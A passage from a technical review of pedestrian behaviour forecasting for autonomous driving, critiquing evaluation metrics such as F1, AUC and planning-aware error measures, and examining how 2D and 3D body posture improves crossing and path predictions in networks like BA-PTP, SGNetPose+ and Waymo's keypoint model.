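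If 5 of the 100 people at the kerb cross, a program that always answers "no" has 95% accuracy but zero recall. F1 is meant to reveal this failure, and here it is zero. But F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so when most people cross, a program that always answers "yes" can score highly. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) showed that always answering "will cross" on PIE's intention labels gives an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.79 and 0.87 for Rasouli and colleagues' own earlier network. The constant answer has an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

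Recent results need the same check. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) tested a network called ADAPT on two versions of JAAD. The last four rows below follow approximately from the published figures:

| | People with behaviour labels | Everyone visible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Precision | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.78 |
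| F1 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Share of samples with a crossing | 70% | 18% |
| Non-crossers correctly identified | 32% | 94% |
| Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| F1 of always answering "crosses" | 0.82 | 0.31 |

ADAPT performed better on the full dataset than on the subset of people with behaviour labels, even though its F1 score was higher on the subset. In every 100 samples from the full dataset, it identified about 14 of the 18 crossers and wrongly predicted that about five others would cross. On the subset, it barely beat giving the same answer for everyone and wrongly predicted that about two-thirds of the non-crossers would cross.

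AUC does not depend on the share of crossers, which makes it safer for comparing datasets, but it gives little indication of how often warnings would be false on an ordinary street. Suppose a program detects 80% of crossers and wrongly flags 10% of non-crossers. About 95% of its warnings are correct if 70% of people cross, but only about 30% are if 5% cross. Li and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects this difference. It also matters how a paper computes AUC. *Pedestrian Action Anticipation using Contextual Feature Fusion in Stacked RNNs* (2020) describes it as reflecting balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of crossers and non-crossers correctly identified. The two are equal only if the program first reduces its scores to yes or no, which discards the ranking AUC is meant to measure.

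Yao and colleagues added a measure, the average score of crossers minus the average score of non-crossers. A larger gap makes it easier to set a threshold. But a network can widen the gap by making all its scores more extreme, without ranking pedestrians more accurately.

### Errors that change what the car does

A one-metre forecasting error matters more when a pedestrian is stepping in front of the car than when they are far along the pavement. Ivanovic and Pavone argued that measures should reflect this in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021), and developed the idea in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021). They wanted a measure that distinguishes harmless errors from dangerous ones, does not depend on a particular planner, and is practical to compute and easy to interpret.

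Their method starts with a cost function, a formula that scores a driving plan by its distance from the lane centre, its steering and acceleration, and its closeness to other road users. They learned the weights of these terms from human driving, using 128 scenes from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. They then calculated how strongly the cost reacts to a small shift in each person's forecast position. This sensitivity g sets the weight of that person's error:

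planning-informed ADE = average over people of f(g) · ADE

In a simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts had the same average displacement error (ADE) of 0.075. One veered into the car's path (g = 0.90) and the other away from it (g = 0.21), while the true path had g = 0.57. The weight was 1 plus any amount by which the forecast's g exceeded the true path's, so the weights were 1.33 and 1. The paper reports a difference of 25%, but by its formula the first score is 33% higher.

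This choice of weight has a serious weakness at the kerb. If a pedestrian is forecast to stay but crosses, the forecast position is out of the car's way, so its g is low and the missed crossing gets no extra weight, whereas a false alarm would. Calculating the sensitivity at the true position as well would correct this. Ivanovic and Pavone checked that their cost function reproduced human driving, but they did not let competing forecasters control a car to test whether the new measure identified the best one.

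In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) combined eight forecasters with two planners, the simple RVO and the more sophisticated DESPOT, in a simulator with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. They ran 50 scenarios per forecaster in each experiment and scored the driving by averaging safety, speed and smoothness. Average displacement error (ADE) on recorded scenes did not predict this score. With DESPOT, larger errors tended to accompany better driving scores.

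They found that the main reason was the fixed recording. In the simulator, a forecast changes how the car moves, other road users respond, and the forecaster faces situations that are not in the recording. ADE measured during the drive was a much better guide to the driving score. The team calculated that this "dynamics gap" explained 77.0% of the mismatch between ADE and driving score for RVO and 70.3% for DESPOT. Switching from one path to several also removed 70% of the mismatch for RVO, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. The correlations rest on only eight forecasters.

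Computing time also affected the scores. When DESPOT had to plan in real time, constant velocity scored 0.753, while a method that searches for similar past paths and needs 0.22 seconds per forecast scored 0.526. When DESPOT had thirty times as long to plan, a simple neural network scored 0.766, slightly higher than constant velocity at 0.761.

Later studies also find a mismatch between forecast error and driving performance, but researchers have not agreed on a replacement measure. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) replayed 50 interactive scenes from the driving dataset nuPlan, with other road users following their recorded paths. One planner used only the most likely forecast, while the other prepared for several. The forecasting network MTR had a minADE of 0.94 m, and the second planner collided in 8% of scenes when using its forecasts. With a version of MTR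 that had 86% fewer parameters, minADE was 0.98 m and the same planner collided in 2% of scenes. The difference is only four collisions against one, which is too few to show that the smaller network is safer. More tellingly, the first planner still collided in 12% of scenes when given perfect forecasts, compared with 2% for the second, so a driving score depends on the planner as well as the forecasts.

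Bouzidi and colleagues found that the simple planner drove worse when forecasts were unstable from one moment to the next, whereas Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between this instability and driving quality. Bouzidi's measure divides the change in the forecast by the pedestrian's speed, so it is undefined for someone standing still at the kerb.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that rewards a wide spread of predicted paths in critical scenes and accuracy in simple ones. Across 9,059 scenes, lower ADE went with worse driving (correlations of −0.34 to −0.40 for three networks), while a higher combined score went with better driving (0.18 to 0.27). These correlations are weak, and they were calculated across scenes rather than across forecasters. Fast traffic on an open road, for example, could produce large errors and still be easy to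 drive in. The spread measure also rewards scattered paths even if none of them is right.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) offers some support for NLL. It compared Trajectron++, an established forecaster, with HAICU, which also takes into account how sure the car is of what kind of road user it has detected. Trajectron++ had the lower minADE at both horizons, and HAICU had the better NLL and the better driving score:

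| Horizon | Forecaster | minADE, best of 5 | NLL | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Trajectron++ | 0.33 m | −1.50 | 0.64 |
| 3 s | HAICU | 0.38 m | −1.68 | 0.72 |
| 8 s | Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 3.29 | 0.55 |
| 8 s | HAICU | 5.70 m | 1.95 | 0.79 |

The difference in driving score at three seconds is within the range of chance, but the one at eight seconds is not.

### A recommended set

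No single measure covers both the path and its consequences. A useful report on a pedestrian forecaster would contain:

- ADE and FDE of the most likely path, in metres, at one, two and three seconds, next to the figures for constant velocity.
- The share of these forecasts with an error above a stated limit, chosen to suit the horizon and the width of a lane.
- minADE and minFDE with the value of k, if there are several paths, always accompanied by NLL.
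- Precision and recall at a stated threshold, AUC, the share of crossers and the score of a constant answer, if the program predicts crossings.
- The square root of any squared pixel error, with the exact definition and a correction for the person's size in the image.
- Collisions and braking in a simulation with a named planner, next to the results for constant velocity and for perfect forecasts.

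An evaluation should report each path measure separately for people who start, stop, walk steadily or stand throughout. The last group reveals false alarms. In the kerb example, the forecast "stays" then has an ADE of 2.1 m for starts and zero for standing, so its failure is obvious. The same table should give the number of people in each group, because results from small groups are uncertain. If a forecaster detects 16 of 20 starts, its recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

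## Adding posture from camera images

### What people can tell from a pedestrian's body

Human observers predict crossings better when they can see the pedestrian's body. Schmidt and Färber (2009), in *Pedestrians at the kerb*, showed people videos of real traffic and asked whether the pedestrian would cross in the next moment. According to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Assistance Systems to Recognize the Behavioral Intention of other Road Users*, four versions of the test each hid something different: the traffic, the feet, the heads, or everything except the pedestrian's position. Only the last version led to more errors. The bodily signs therefore seem to overlap, so an observer who cannot see the legs can still use the head and trunk. This is encouraging for a forecaster that will often miss some joints, although the experiment may have failed to detect a small effect.

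Kalantarov, Riemer and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Pedestrians’ road crossing decisions and body parts’ movements*, measured the order in which parts of the body move when a person starts to cross. Twenty young adults stood beside a screen showing traffic and crossed a strip as wide as a one-lane road, while ten cameras tracked markers on their bodies. Among those under no time pressure, the head and shoulders started forward 0.86 seconds before the ankle lifted, the hip, elbow and wrist 0.58 seconds before, and the knee 0.35 seconds before. A car at 50 km/h covers 12 m in 0.86 seconds. A car's camera would detect the movement later, because the laboratory system located markers to within a millimetre, whereas at a distance of 30 m a head that leans 5 cm towards the road moves less than two pixels in the image (with the camera constant of 1,000 pixels used earlier). The analysis covers only crossings,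 so it does not show how often people lean forward without crossing.

Head movements may give the earliest sign of whether people still walking towards the kerb will cross. In *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed*, Theisen, Bergen and colleagues had 36 people walk on a treadmill through a virtual city and analysed data from 32 of them. In the first three seconds after a car could come into view, head-turning speed distinguished people who would cross in front of it from those who would wait with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for walking speed. People who were going to cross looked away from the car to check the other side, while those who waited kept watching it. By the time they reached the kerb, walking speed had an AUC of 0.99 and head-turning speed 0.77. The early advantage of head-turning speed was not statistically significant under every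 data-smoothing method, and the virtual cars never reacted to the pedestrian.

People often forecast pedestrians' movements wrongly, even when they can see the whole scene. *Exploring Collective Theory of Mind on Pedestrian Behavioral Intentions* (Elahi, Li and Tian, 2024) used 70 clips from a car's camera, each stopped one, three or five seconds before a chosen moment. In 34 of them, the pedestrian started or stopped walking at that moment. When asked what the pedestrian would be doing, ten viewers' combined answers predicted only 5 of the 34 changes. Most viewers expected people to carry on as before, which is also the constant-velocity forecast. When asked whether the pedestrian would change what they were doing, viewers predicted 27 of the changes, but false alarms rose from 4 to 16 among the 36 people who carried on. For people standing still, the published percentages imply that viewers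 predicted 15 of 16 starts, with false alarms for 9 of the 18 who stayed put. Much of the improvement therefore came from viewers being more ready to expect a change.

### From a picture to numbers

Some pose estimators work on a crop, the part of the image inside one person's bounding box, so a badly placed box can cut off the feet. Ghiya and colleagues used one of these, ViTPose, for their forecaster SGNetPose+. Other estimators search the whole image. Czech and colleagues used one that finds people and their joints together, then matched each hand-drawn box to the detection with the highest intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

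SGNetPose+ receives 13 keypoints per person: the nose and both shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. Each has a horizontal and a vertical position, which makes 26 numbers per frame. BA-PTP (Behavior-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction), the network of Czech and colleagues, receives 17 keypoints, or 34 numbers per frame. It therefore receives 510 numbers about posture and 60 about the bounding box over the 15 frames of a half-second window.

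These numbers need rescaling, and the choice of scale affects what a network can learn from them. Czech and colleagues divide each horizontal position by the width of the image and each vertical one by its height, so an ankle at pixel (960, 700) in a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 becomes (0.50, 0.65). The result still shows where in the picture the person is and how large they appear. To keep only the shape of the body, one can measure each joint from the hip and divide by the height h of the person's box:

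x′ = (x − x_hip) / h, y′ = (y − y_hip) / h

Joint angles also remove position and size. If u is the line from the knee to the hip and v the line from the knee to the ankle, the angle at the knee is

θ = arccos( u · v / (|u| |v|) )

and a straight leg gives 180°. Ghiya and colleagues computed 12 such angles, six on each side of the body (neck, armpit, elbow, torso, thigh and knee). Angles calculated in this way are the same for a person and their mirror image, so they do not show whether someone is facing the road or has their back to it.

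BA-PTP processes each kind of input with its own encoder, a recurrent network that takes in the frames one after another and condenses them into 256 numbers. Attention then weighs the results twice, first the frames within each input and then the inputs against each other. In its basic form, attention calculates a score s for each input and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

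Scores of 2 for the boxes, 1 for the keypoints and 0 for body orientation give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network calculates new scores for each pedestrian, so it can learn to rely on posture only where posture is useful. A decoder combines the weighted summary with the car's speed and turning rate at each future moment and returns the forecast boxes.

The contribution of the separate encoders is less clear. In the 2022 version of BA-PTP, a single encoder for all inputs gave a final squared error of 2,025 on the European dataset ECP-Intention, against 1,966 for separate encoders, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. Czech, Braun and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with an improved network in *Behavior-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Ego-Centric Camera Views* and found errors of 2,406 for the single encoder and 1,579 for separate ones. But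 this single encoder did worse than separate encoders that received no posture (2,204). It also had fewer adjustable weights, which the team suggests as a cause. A larger single encoder would have made the comparison fairer.

### BA-PTP: an early gain from posture

The 2022 version of BA-PTP was an early demonstration that posture can improve path forecasts in the image plane. Body orientation and keypoints together cut the final squared error of the box centre from 2,699 to 1,966 on ECP-Intention and from 1,814 to 1,513 on PIE, the Toronto dataset. The table gives the square roots, in pixels:

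| Inputs | ECP-Intention, after 1.6 s | PIE, after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes and the car's speed | 85.4 | 42.6 |
| The same, with the car's turning rate | 52.0 | – |
| With body orientation added | 48.5 | 41.5 |
| With keypoints added | 47.4 | 39.1 |
| With both added | 44.3 | 38.9 |

In the last three rows, the ECP-Intention figures include the car's turning rate and the PIE figures do not. Posture reduced the error by 7.6 pixels (15%) on ECP-Intention and by 3.7 pixels (9%) on PIE, which would be about 15 cm and 7 cm for a person 20 m away. Adding the turning rate reduced the error on ECP-Intention by 33 pixels, more than four times as much as posture did. A team whose forecaster does not yet account for the car's turning should therefore add that before posture.

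Posture helped more over longer horizons. On PIE, adding body orientation and keypoints barely changed the squared error over the first half second (55 without them, 56 with them) but lowered it by 14% over 1.5 seconds. This fits the idea that posture reveals changes before they affect the path. The gain may not keep growing, however, since Herman and colleagues found no significant benefit from head and body direction at three and four seconds once their network had a street map.

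Some of the gain from keypoints may not come from posture. Czech and colleagues subtract the first observed box from all later ones, which removes the pedestrian's position and size in the image. The keypoints, which are scaled by the size of the image, restore this information. Position and size matter when the camera is in a moving car, because the same car motion shifts a near pedestrian further across the image than a distant one. Czech and colleagues did not test body-centred keypoints, which would have settled the question. Body orientation is better evidence that posture helps, since an angle contains no information about position or size. Adding it alone lowered the error on ECP-Intention by 3.4 pixels.

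The 2023 version also tests whether keypoints help merely by providing steadier reference points. The bounding box around a pedestrian's body widens and narrows with every stride, which makes the recorded motion unsteady. Czech and colleagues therefore added a box around the head, whose shape hardly changes, and the final error on ECP-Intention fell from 50.1 to 46.9 pixels. Adding keypoints lowered it further, to 42.3 pixels, so steadier reference points don't fully explain their benefit.

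Czech and colleagues mention two other networks that gained less from posture. One used keypoints to estimate intention, which only marginally improved the path forecast on PIE. In the other, body orientation improved the crossing prediction but made the path forecast worse.

The 2022 test was easier than real driving in two ways. First, it used body orientations that annotators had labelled by hand on ECP-Intention. This mattered little, since the final error rose only from 44.3 to 45.0 pixels when a network estimated orientation instead. Second, the inputs included the car's recorded future speed and turning rate, which is a more serious problem because these can reveal the driver's reaction.

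In 2023 the team replaced these values with a forecast of the car's motion. The forecast uses the car's past motion and points along its intended route, which the researchers took from the path it actually drove, without the timing. Posture still helped:

| Source of the car's future motion | Dataset | Final error without posture | With posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | ECP-Intention | 46.9 px | 39.7 px |
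| Forecast | ECP-Intention | 53.7 px | 48.4 px |
| Recording | PIE | 41.8 px | 37.7 px |
| Forecast | PIE | 44.0 px | 39.9 px |

The gain stayed at about 4 pixels on PIE but shrank from 7.2 to 5.3 pixels on ECP-Intention, perhaps because errors in forecasting the car's turns hide some of what posture adds.

Using posture improved the forecasts in some published examples and worsened them in another. In two scenes, people facing the street began to walk onto it, and only the network with posture forecast this. In another scene from the 2022 paper, a pedestrian who was crossing suddenly stopped. The networks without posture correctly forecast that the person would stand still, but the one with posture placed them further out on the street. Czech and colleagues suspect that attention gave the boxes too little weight. A person's body can stay in a walking pose for a moment after they stop moving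 forward, and during that moment the boxes are a better guide to their movement.

The 2023 version correctly forecast the sudden stop in its example, but none of the networks forecast a pedestrian setting off through heavy traffic, and the one with posture placed the person on the pavement. The team points out that BA-PTP returns a single path, so it cannot show that the person might either wait or go. Neither paper reports the error for starts and stops separately, and a handful of scenes cannot show whether posture prevents more mistakes at the kerb than it causes.

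### SGNetPose+: large gains on one dataset, hardly any on the other

Ghiya and colleagues added posture to SGNet, a forecaster that first estimates a rough goal for each future moment. A second encoder processes the keypoints or the joint angles and sends its output straight to the decoder. The candidate goals still depend only on the bounding boxes.

On JAAD, the dataset of short clips mostly from Ukraine, keypoints cut all six squared errors in the comparison, by 7% to 17%. On PIE they cut the error over half a second by 7% and the error over 1.5 seconds by 1%, while the error at the final moment rose slightly. The square roots of the final-position errors, in pixels, were:

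| Inputs | JAAD | PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | 32.4 | 16.8 |
| Boxes and keypoints | 29.5 | 16.9 |
| Boxes and joint angles | 33.1 | 16.5 |

Joint angles made every result on JAAD worse and slightly improved every result on PIE. Ghiya and colleagues suggest that a network needs more data to benefit from angles. They attribute the small gain from keypoints on PIE to the dataset's size, since a network trained on many examples may benefit less from extra information. If so, the benefit of posture on JAAD might also shrink with more training data. Another possible reason angles performed poorly is that they don't preserve the direction a pedestrian is facing.

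The size of these effects is uncertain. The paper gives one figure per network and doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs. Its curves show the final squared error of plain SGNet on JAAD jumping from about 1,700 to 2,200 during training. That change of about 500 is larger than the 170 by which keypoints lowered the same measure. BA-PTP's figures are more reliable because they are averages over four runs.

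SGNetPose+'s errors on PIE are not comparable with BA-PTP's, although they look far smaller. Plain SGNet has a final squared error of 1,761 on PIE in Czech and colleagues' comparison but 282 in Ghiya and colleagues', probably mainly because the second figure counts only the best of several candidate paths. The two comparisons also used different sets of people.

### When joints are missing

Ghiya and colleagues dropped people whose joints the pose estimator could not find. This reduced the training data on JAAD from 200 batches to 59 and the test data from 161 to 51. On PIE, the training data fell only from 524 batches to 433. To make up for the loss on JAAD, they mirrored the remaining videos, which doubled the number of batches in both the training and test sets. Because mirroring adds no new pedestrians, the doubled test set is no more informative about people in general than the original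 51 batches.

Plain SGNet trained and ran on the same reduced data, so the comparison is fair for people whose joints are visible. But boxes are available for everyone the detector finds, so a network that needs only boxes could have trained on all 200 batches. The paper does not test whether posture with 59 batches beats boxes with 200, which is the choice a developer faces. Even if the gain on JAAD is real, it applies to about a third of the test data. If the other two thirds had errors of the same size and gained nothing, the 17% reduction in squared error would shrink to about 5% overall.

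BA-PTP keeps all pedestrians in the data and masks missing values, so the network skips those values instead of treating them as measurements. Its results on PIE are therefore averages over people with and without usable joints, which is closer to what a car would encounter. Czech and colleagues do not report how often joints were missing, so the gain for clearly visible people may be larger than the average. The program also has to mark missing joints explicitly, because a missing ankle stored only as (0, 0) would appear to jump to the top left corner of the picture.

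A third option is to estimate the missing positions. When an ankle disappears behind a parked car for three frames and then reappears, a program can draw a straight line between the known positions before and after the gap. If the ankle is still hidden in the latest frame, there is no later position to connect to, so the program has to extrapolate as if the leg kept moving as before. Like the constant-velocity forecast, this fails when someone starts or stops.

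The BA-PTP results can leave out longer occlusions entirely. Where frames of a pedestrian were missing, for instance because something hid the person, Czech and colleagues split the recording into separate tracks, so each test sample is an unbroken view of one person. A car has to forecast through such breaks, and the published errors don't show how well BA-PTP would do this.

### Small and distant figures

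Posture is hardest to measure at the distances where a forecast is most useful. The table assumes the camera constant of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall and a lower leg of 40 cm. Its last column shows how much the leg's apparent direction changes if the estimator misplaces the ankle sideways by three pixels.

| Distance | Height in the picture | Lower leg | Error in the leg's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
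| 11 m | 155 px | 36 px | 5° |
| 23 m (emergency stop from 50 km/h) | 74 px | 17 px | 10° |
| 39 m (comfortable stop from 50 km/h) | 44 px | 10 px | 16° |

Motion blur adds to the difficulty. When the car turns at 20 degrees per second, an exposure of a hundredth of a second blurs the image by about 3.5 pixels, a third of the leg length listed in the table for the most distant pedestrian.

The results for BA-PTP and SGNetPose+ are not broken down by the pedestrian's height in the picture, so they cannot show at what distance posture stops helping. In *A Pipeline for Evaluation of Keypoint-Based Bounding Boxes for Multi-Scale Pedestrians*, Ahmed, Huda and colleagues (2026) criticise similar omissions in earlier work, writing that many studies neither check the accuracy of their keypoints nor report how many pedestrians remained usable. One earlier crossing predictor considered only people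 more than 50 pixels wide. In their own tests on JAAD and PIE, Ahmed and colleagues count people at least 150 pixels tall as being of reasonable size. By the table's assumptions, those people are within about 11 m of the camera, too close for a car at 50 km/h to stop in time.

Their method, KeyEval, checks keypoints on datasets that have no keypoint labels. It first discards joints with a confidence below 0.5 and draws the tightest box around the rest. If the IoU between this box and the hand-drawn one exceeds a threshold, the keypoints count as correct and become training examples for the pose estimator, which makes new predictions for the next round. To obtain more examples of small people, the team also shrank pictures of large ones together with their keypoints. This increased the number of small people from JAAD about sevenfold and nearly doubled the number from PIE.

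After this training, the estimator reached an average precision (a measure that combines the share of correct detections with the share of people found) of 72% on JAAD and 76% on PIE. The team reports improvements of 11% and 19%, respectively. The estimator still did worse on small figures than on large ones, and the other pose estimators the team tried did even worse on small figures.

These percentages measure how well boxes match, which is a weak test of whether the joints are placed correctly. Only the outermost joints determine the box, so an estimator could swap the left and right knees, or misplace both, without changing it. The threshold is also low. Ahmed and colleagues found that an IoU of 0.3 gave the most correct detections, because a box around the joints is always smaller than one around the whole body. But a keypoint box of 36 by 75 pixels that lies entirely inside a hand-drawn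 box of 60 by 150 also has an IoU of 0.3, although the keypoints span only half of the person's height and may not include the legs. Keypoints that pass this way then become training examples, so the estimator can be trained on its own mistakes.

This test works especially poorly for people who stand upright. Their joints lie almost in a vertical line, so the box around them is narrow and the IoU is low even when every joint is in the right place. Raising the threshold would remove many of these people from the training examples, and they include the pedestrians waiting at the kerb, for whom past positions are least useful.

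## Adding posture in three dimensions

BA-PTP and SGNetPose+ take keypoints as 2D image coordinates. Models that forecast paths in metres on a map can use 3D joint positions.

### What the third dimension adds

Suppose a person 20 m away is in mid-stride, with their feet 60 cm apart. With the camera constant of 1,000 pixels, the feet are 30 pixels apart in the picture if the person is walking across the camera's view, but almost in line if the person is walking towards the camera. In space the distance is 60 cm either way. A network with 2D keypoints has to learn what a stride looks like from every side, whereas a program can turn 3D keypoints to a standard view. If k is the position of a joint, p the position of the body and φ the direction the person faces, the standardised joint is

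k′ = R(−φ) · (k − p)

where R is a rotation about the vertical axis. Every skeleton then stands on the same spot and faces the same way. The forecaster can still receive p and φ separately, so it knows whether the person is facing the road.

Li and colleagues chose 3D keypoints for this reason, and because the joints are then in the same coordinate system as the path. The car's own motion also no longer affects the skeletons' positions, since the car's software records its position at each moment and can place every skeleton on the same map. The difficulty is determining how far away each joint is.

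### From laser points to joints

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-modal 3D Human Pose Estimation with 2D Weak Supervision in Autonomous Driving*, combined camera pictures with lidar. Their method, developed at Waymo, has three steps:

1. A network searches the picture of a person for 13 joints and returns, for each joint, a map of how likely it is to be at each place.
2. A program projects 256 laser points into the picture and reads off the 13 likelihoods at each point. Every laser point now has 16 numbers: three coordinates and 13 likelihoods.
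3. A second network processes all the points together and returns three coordinates for each joint.

Labelling joints in 3D by hand is expensive, so the team trained the method on 2D labels for about 155,000 pedestrians. To estimate each labelled joint's 3D position, a program averaged the positions of the laser points around it in the image, weighting the closest points most. Laser points lie on skin and clothing while joints are inside the body, so these training positions are probably slightly too close to the sensor.

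On 986 pedestrians with hand-labelled 3D joints, the average error in joint position was 10.3 cm with camera and lidar together and 10.8 cm with lidar alone. It was 13.9 cm when a network found the joints in the camera image and lidar was used only to estimate their depth. Adding the camera image to lidar helped most at the wrists, where the error fell from 16.5 cm to 13.2 cm. The error fell by half a centimetre or less at the knees and ankles, and rose at the hips.

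An error of 10 cm is large compared with the forward lean that can precede a step. The movement is still measurable if the error stays the same from one frame to the next, but Zheng and colleagues tested single moments, so they did not check whether it did. They also scored only visible joints.

### A network shaped like a skeleton

A plain list of coordinates does not show which joints are connected. *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Yan, Xiong and Lin, 2018) builds these connections into ST-GCN, a network for recognising actions in videos. Li and colleagues use the same layers to encode keypoints.

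The network treats each joint in each frame as a node, so 13 joints over 20 frames give 260 nodes. Bones link the nodes within a frame, and each joint also links to itself in the next frame. Each node starts with the joint's coordinates and, in Li's version, a score for how visible the joint is.

Each layer then updates every node from its neighbours. Within one frame, the new value of joint i is

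f_new(i) = Σ f(j) · w(j) / Z(j)

The sum covers joint i and the joints directly connected to it. The network learns the weight w(j), which depends on which of three groups joint j belongs to: joint i itself, neighbours nearer the centre of the body, or neighbours further out. Z(j) is the number of joints in that group.

The knee, for example, has the hip and the ankle as neighbours. The table gives the forward positions of all three joints in metres, measured from the hip, and two possible updates. The first update treats the joints as one group and gives each a weight of 1. The second gives the knee a weight of 1 and the hip and ankle −0.5 each.

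| Leg | Hip | Knee | Ankle | One weight | Three weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, swung forward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bent | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

For the bent leg, the three-weight update is 0.2 − 0.5 · 0 − 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.15, which measures how far the knee sticks out. The one-weight update is only an average, and its value is the same for both legs. Yan and colleagues found the same weakness on internet videos of 400 kinds of action, where accuracy was 19.3% with one weight and 29.9% with three.

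The layer then combines each joint's values over time. If a knee's bend is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in three successive frames, weights of −1, 0 and 1 give 0.10, which shows that the knee is bending further. ST-GCN does this over nine frames and calculates 64 to 256 such values per node. Each layer carries information one bone further, so after nine layers any joint can influence any other. Averaging over all nodes then reduces the sequence to 256 numbers.

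### Waymo's study of crossing and path

Li and colleagues encode the pedestrian's body keypoints with the skeleton network and the surroundings with a separate context encoder. The surroundings include other road users' paths but not their posture. A small recurrent network encodes the pedestrian's own past path. Attention combines these encodings to predict the crossing probability and six candidate paths, each built towards a possible end point.

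Both outputs depend on the same encoders, so training on one also changes what the other receives. Three auxiliary tasks train the keypoint encoder further:

- In the jigsaw task, a program cuts the 20 frames into four pieces and shuffles them, and the network has to identify which of the 24 possible orders it has received. The program shuffles only the joints' positions relative to the body's centre, because the path would otherwise give the answer away.
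- In keypoint prediction, the network forecasts where the joints will be.
- In contrastive learning, a program makes two shuffled versions of each sequence. The network has to give them similar encodings and keep these distinct from the encodings of other sequences.

The jigsaw and contrastive tasks seem to conflict, since the first requires the network to detect the order of the pieces and the second rewards it for ignoring that order. A separate output stage and a very small weight for the contrastive task may limit the conflict.

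The team trained on two million samples from Waymo's own recordings and tested on 918,049, with two seconds of observation and a horizon of four seconds. The comparison network, TNT, has no keypoints. Path errors are in metres:

| Network | Crossing accuracy | Precision | minADE, best of 6 | minFDE, best of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNT, path only | – | – | 0.404 | 0.703 |
| TNT, path and crossing | 0.959 | 0.893 | 0.418 | 0.733 |
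| Keypoints, path only | – | – | 0.397 | 0.704 |
| Keypoints, crossing only | 0.960 | 0.900 | – | – |
| Keypoints, path and crossing | 0.963 | 0.900 | 0.382 | 0.682 |
| The same, with jigsaw | 0.979 | 0.937 | 0.392 | 0.685 |
| The same, with jigsaw and keypoint prediction | 0.978 | 0.936 | 0.384 | 0.665 |
| Full network | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.373 | 0.638 |

(The text of the paper describes the full network as using all three auxiliary tasks, but its table of results lists only the jigsaw and contrastive learning.)

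Adding keypoints alone lowered minADE by less than a centimetre and did not change minFDE. Joint training improved the forecast with keypoints but worsened it without them, perhaps because the network learned from the crossing labels which postures matter. Compared with TNT trained on paths alone, the full network lowered minADE by 3 cm (8%) and minFDE by 6.5 cm (9%).

Accuracy in identifying whether a pedestrian was crossing rose from 95.9% to 98.0%, which roughly halved the share of wrong answers. Always answering "not crossing" would be 70% accurate. The published precision and F1 imply that false alarms fell from about 32,000 to 17,000 and misses from about 6,000 to 2,500. Nearly all of this improvement came with the jigsaw task, which also made the path forecast slightly worse. These figures concern whether someone is crossing at that moment, so they do not show how well the network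 would predict that someone at the kerb is about to step out.

Li and colleagues also tested path forecasts on the public Waymo Open Dataset, which has no crossing labels and no street map:

| Network | minADE, best of 6 | minFDE, best of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | 0.249 m | 0.494 m |
| Keypoints | 0.239 m | 0.451 m |
| Keypoints and auxiliary tasks | 0.237 m | 0.442 m |

Errors were lower throughout because hand-drawn bounding boxes removed much of the noise from the paths. Here keypoints alone cut minFDE by 9%, although they had not reduced it in the company's recordings. One possible reason is the lack of a street map, since posture also added little at longer horizons in Herman and colleagues' study once a map was included.

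Two examples show what posture can contribute. In the first, a person on the road was bending down to pick something up. The network without keypoints gave a crossing probability of 0.52, apparently because the person was on the road, while the network with keypoints gave 0.20. In the second, a person stopped waving and began to turn towards the road. Adding keypoints raised the crossing probability from 0.29 to 0.61 before the person's path had changed much. With a threshold of 0.5, adding keypoints would have changed the prediction in both cases.

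The study does not show how often this happens. It does not separate people who start walking from people who keep walking, and it reports neither the error of the most likely path nor the number of pedestrians behind the 918,049 samples. Each result is a single figure with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a centimetre could be due to variation between runs.

### Robots among walkers

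Posture should help most when a person has just come into view and their past path is unknown. In *Robots That Can See*, Salzmann, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this with the Human Scene Transformer, a network that forecasts the paths of everyone near a robot. They forecast paths four seconds ahead on JRDB, a dataset recorded by a robot in indoor and outdoor scenes.

They estimated 33 joints in space from ordinary pictures. Many 3D poses produce the same picture, so the labels for training their pose estimator came from a search for the pose k that minimises

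|r(k) − k₂| + λ · p(k)

Here r(k) is the projection of the pose onto the image, k₂ denotes the labelled 2D joints, and p(k) penalises poses that a human body cannot adopt, such as one with the head turned backwards. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without posture, the forecast error was three times as large at first detection as with two seconds of history. Adding keypoints reduced the error by up to 11% at first detection and by 5% to 10% when more history was available. In one scene, a person came through a door, and the network without keypoints forecast that they would stand still. With keypoints from a single frame, it forecast the right walking direction. A car can face the same situation when a pedestrian first appears close to it, as happened in Tartu.

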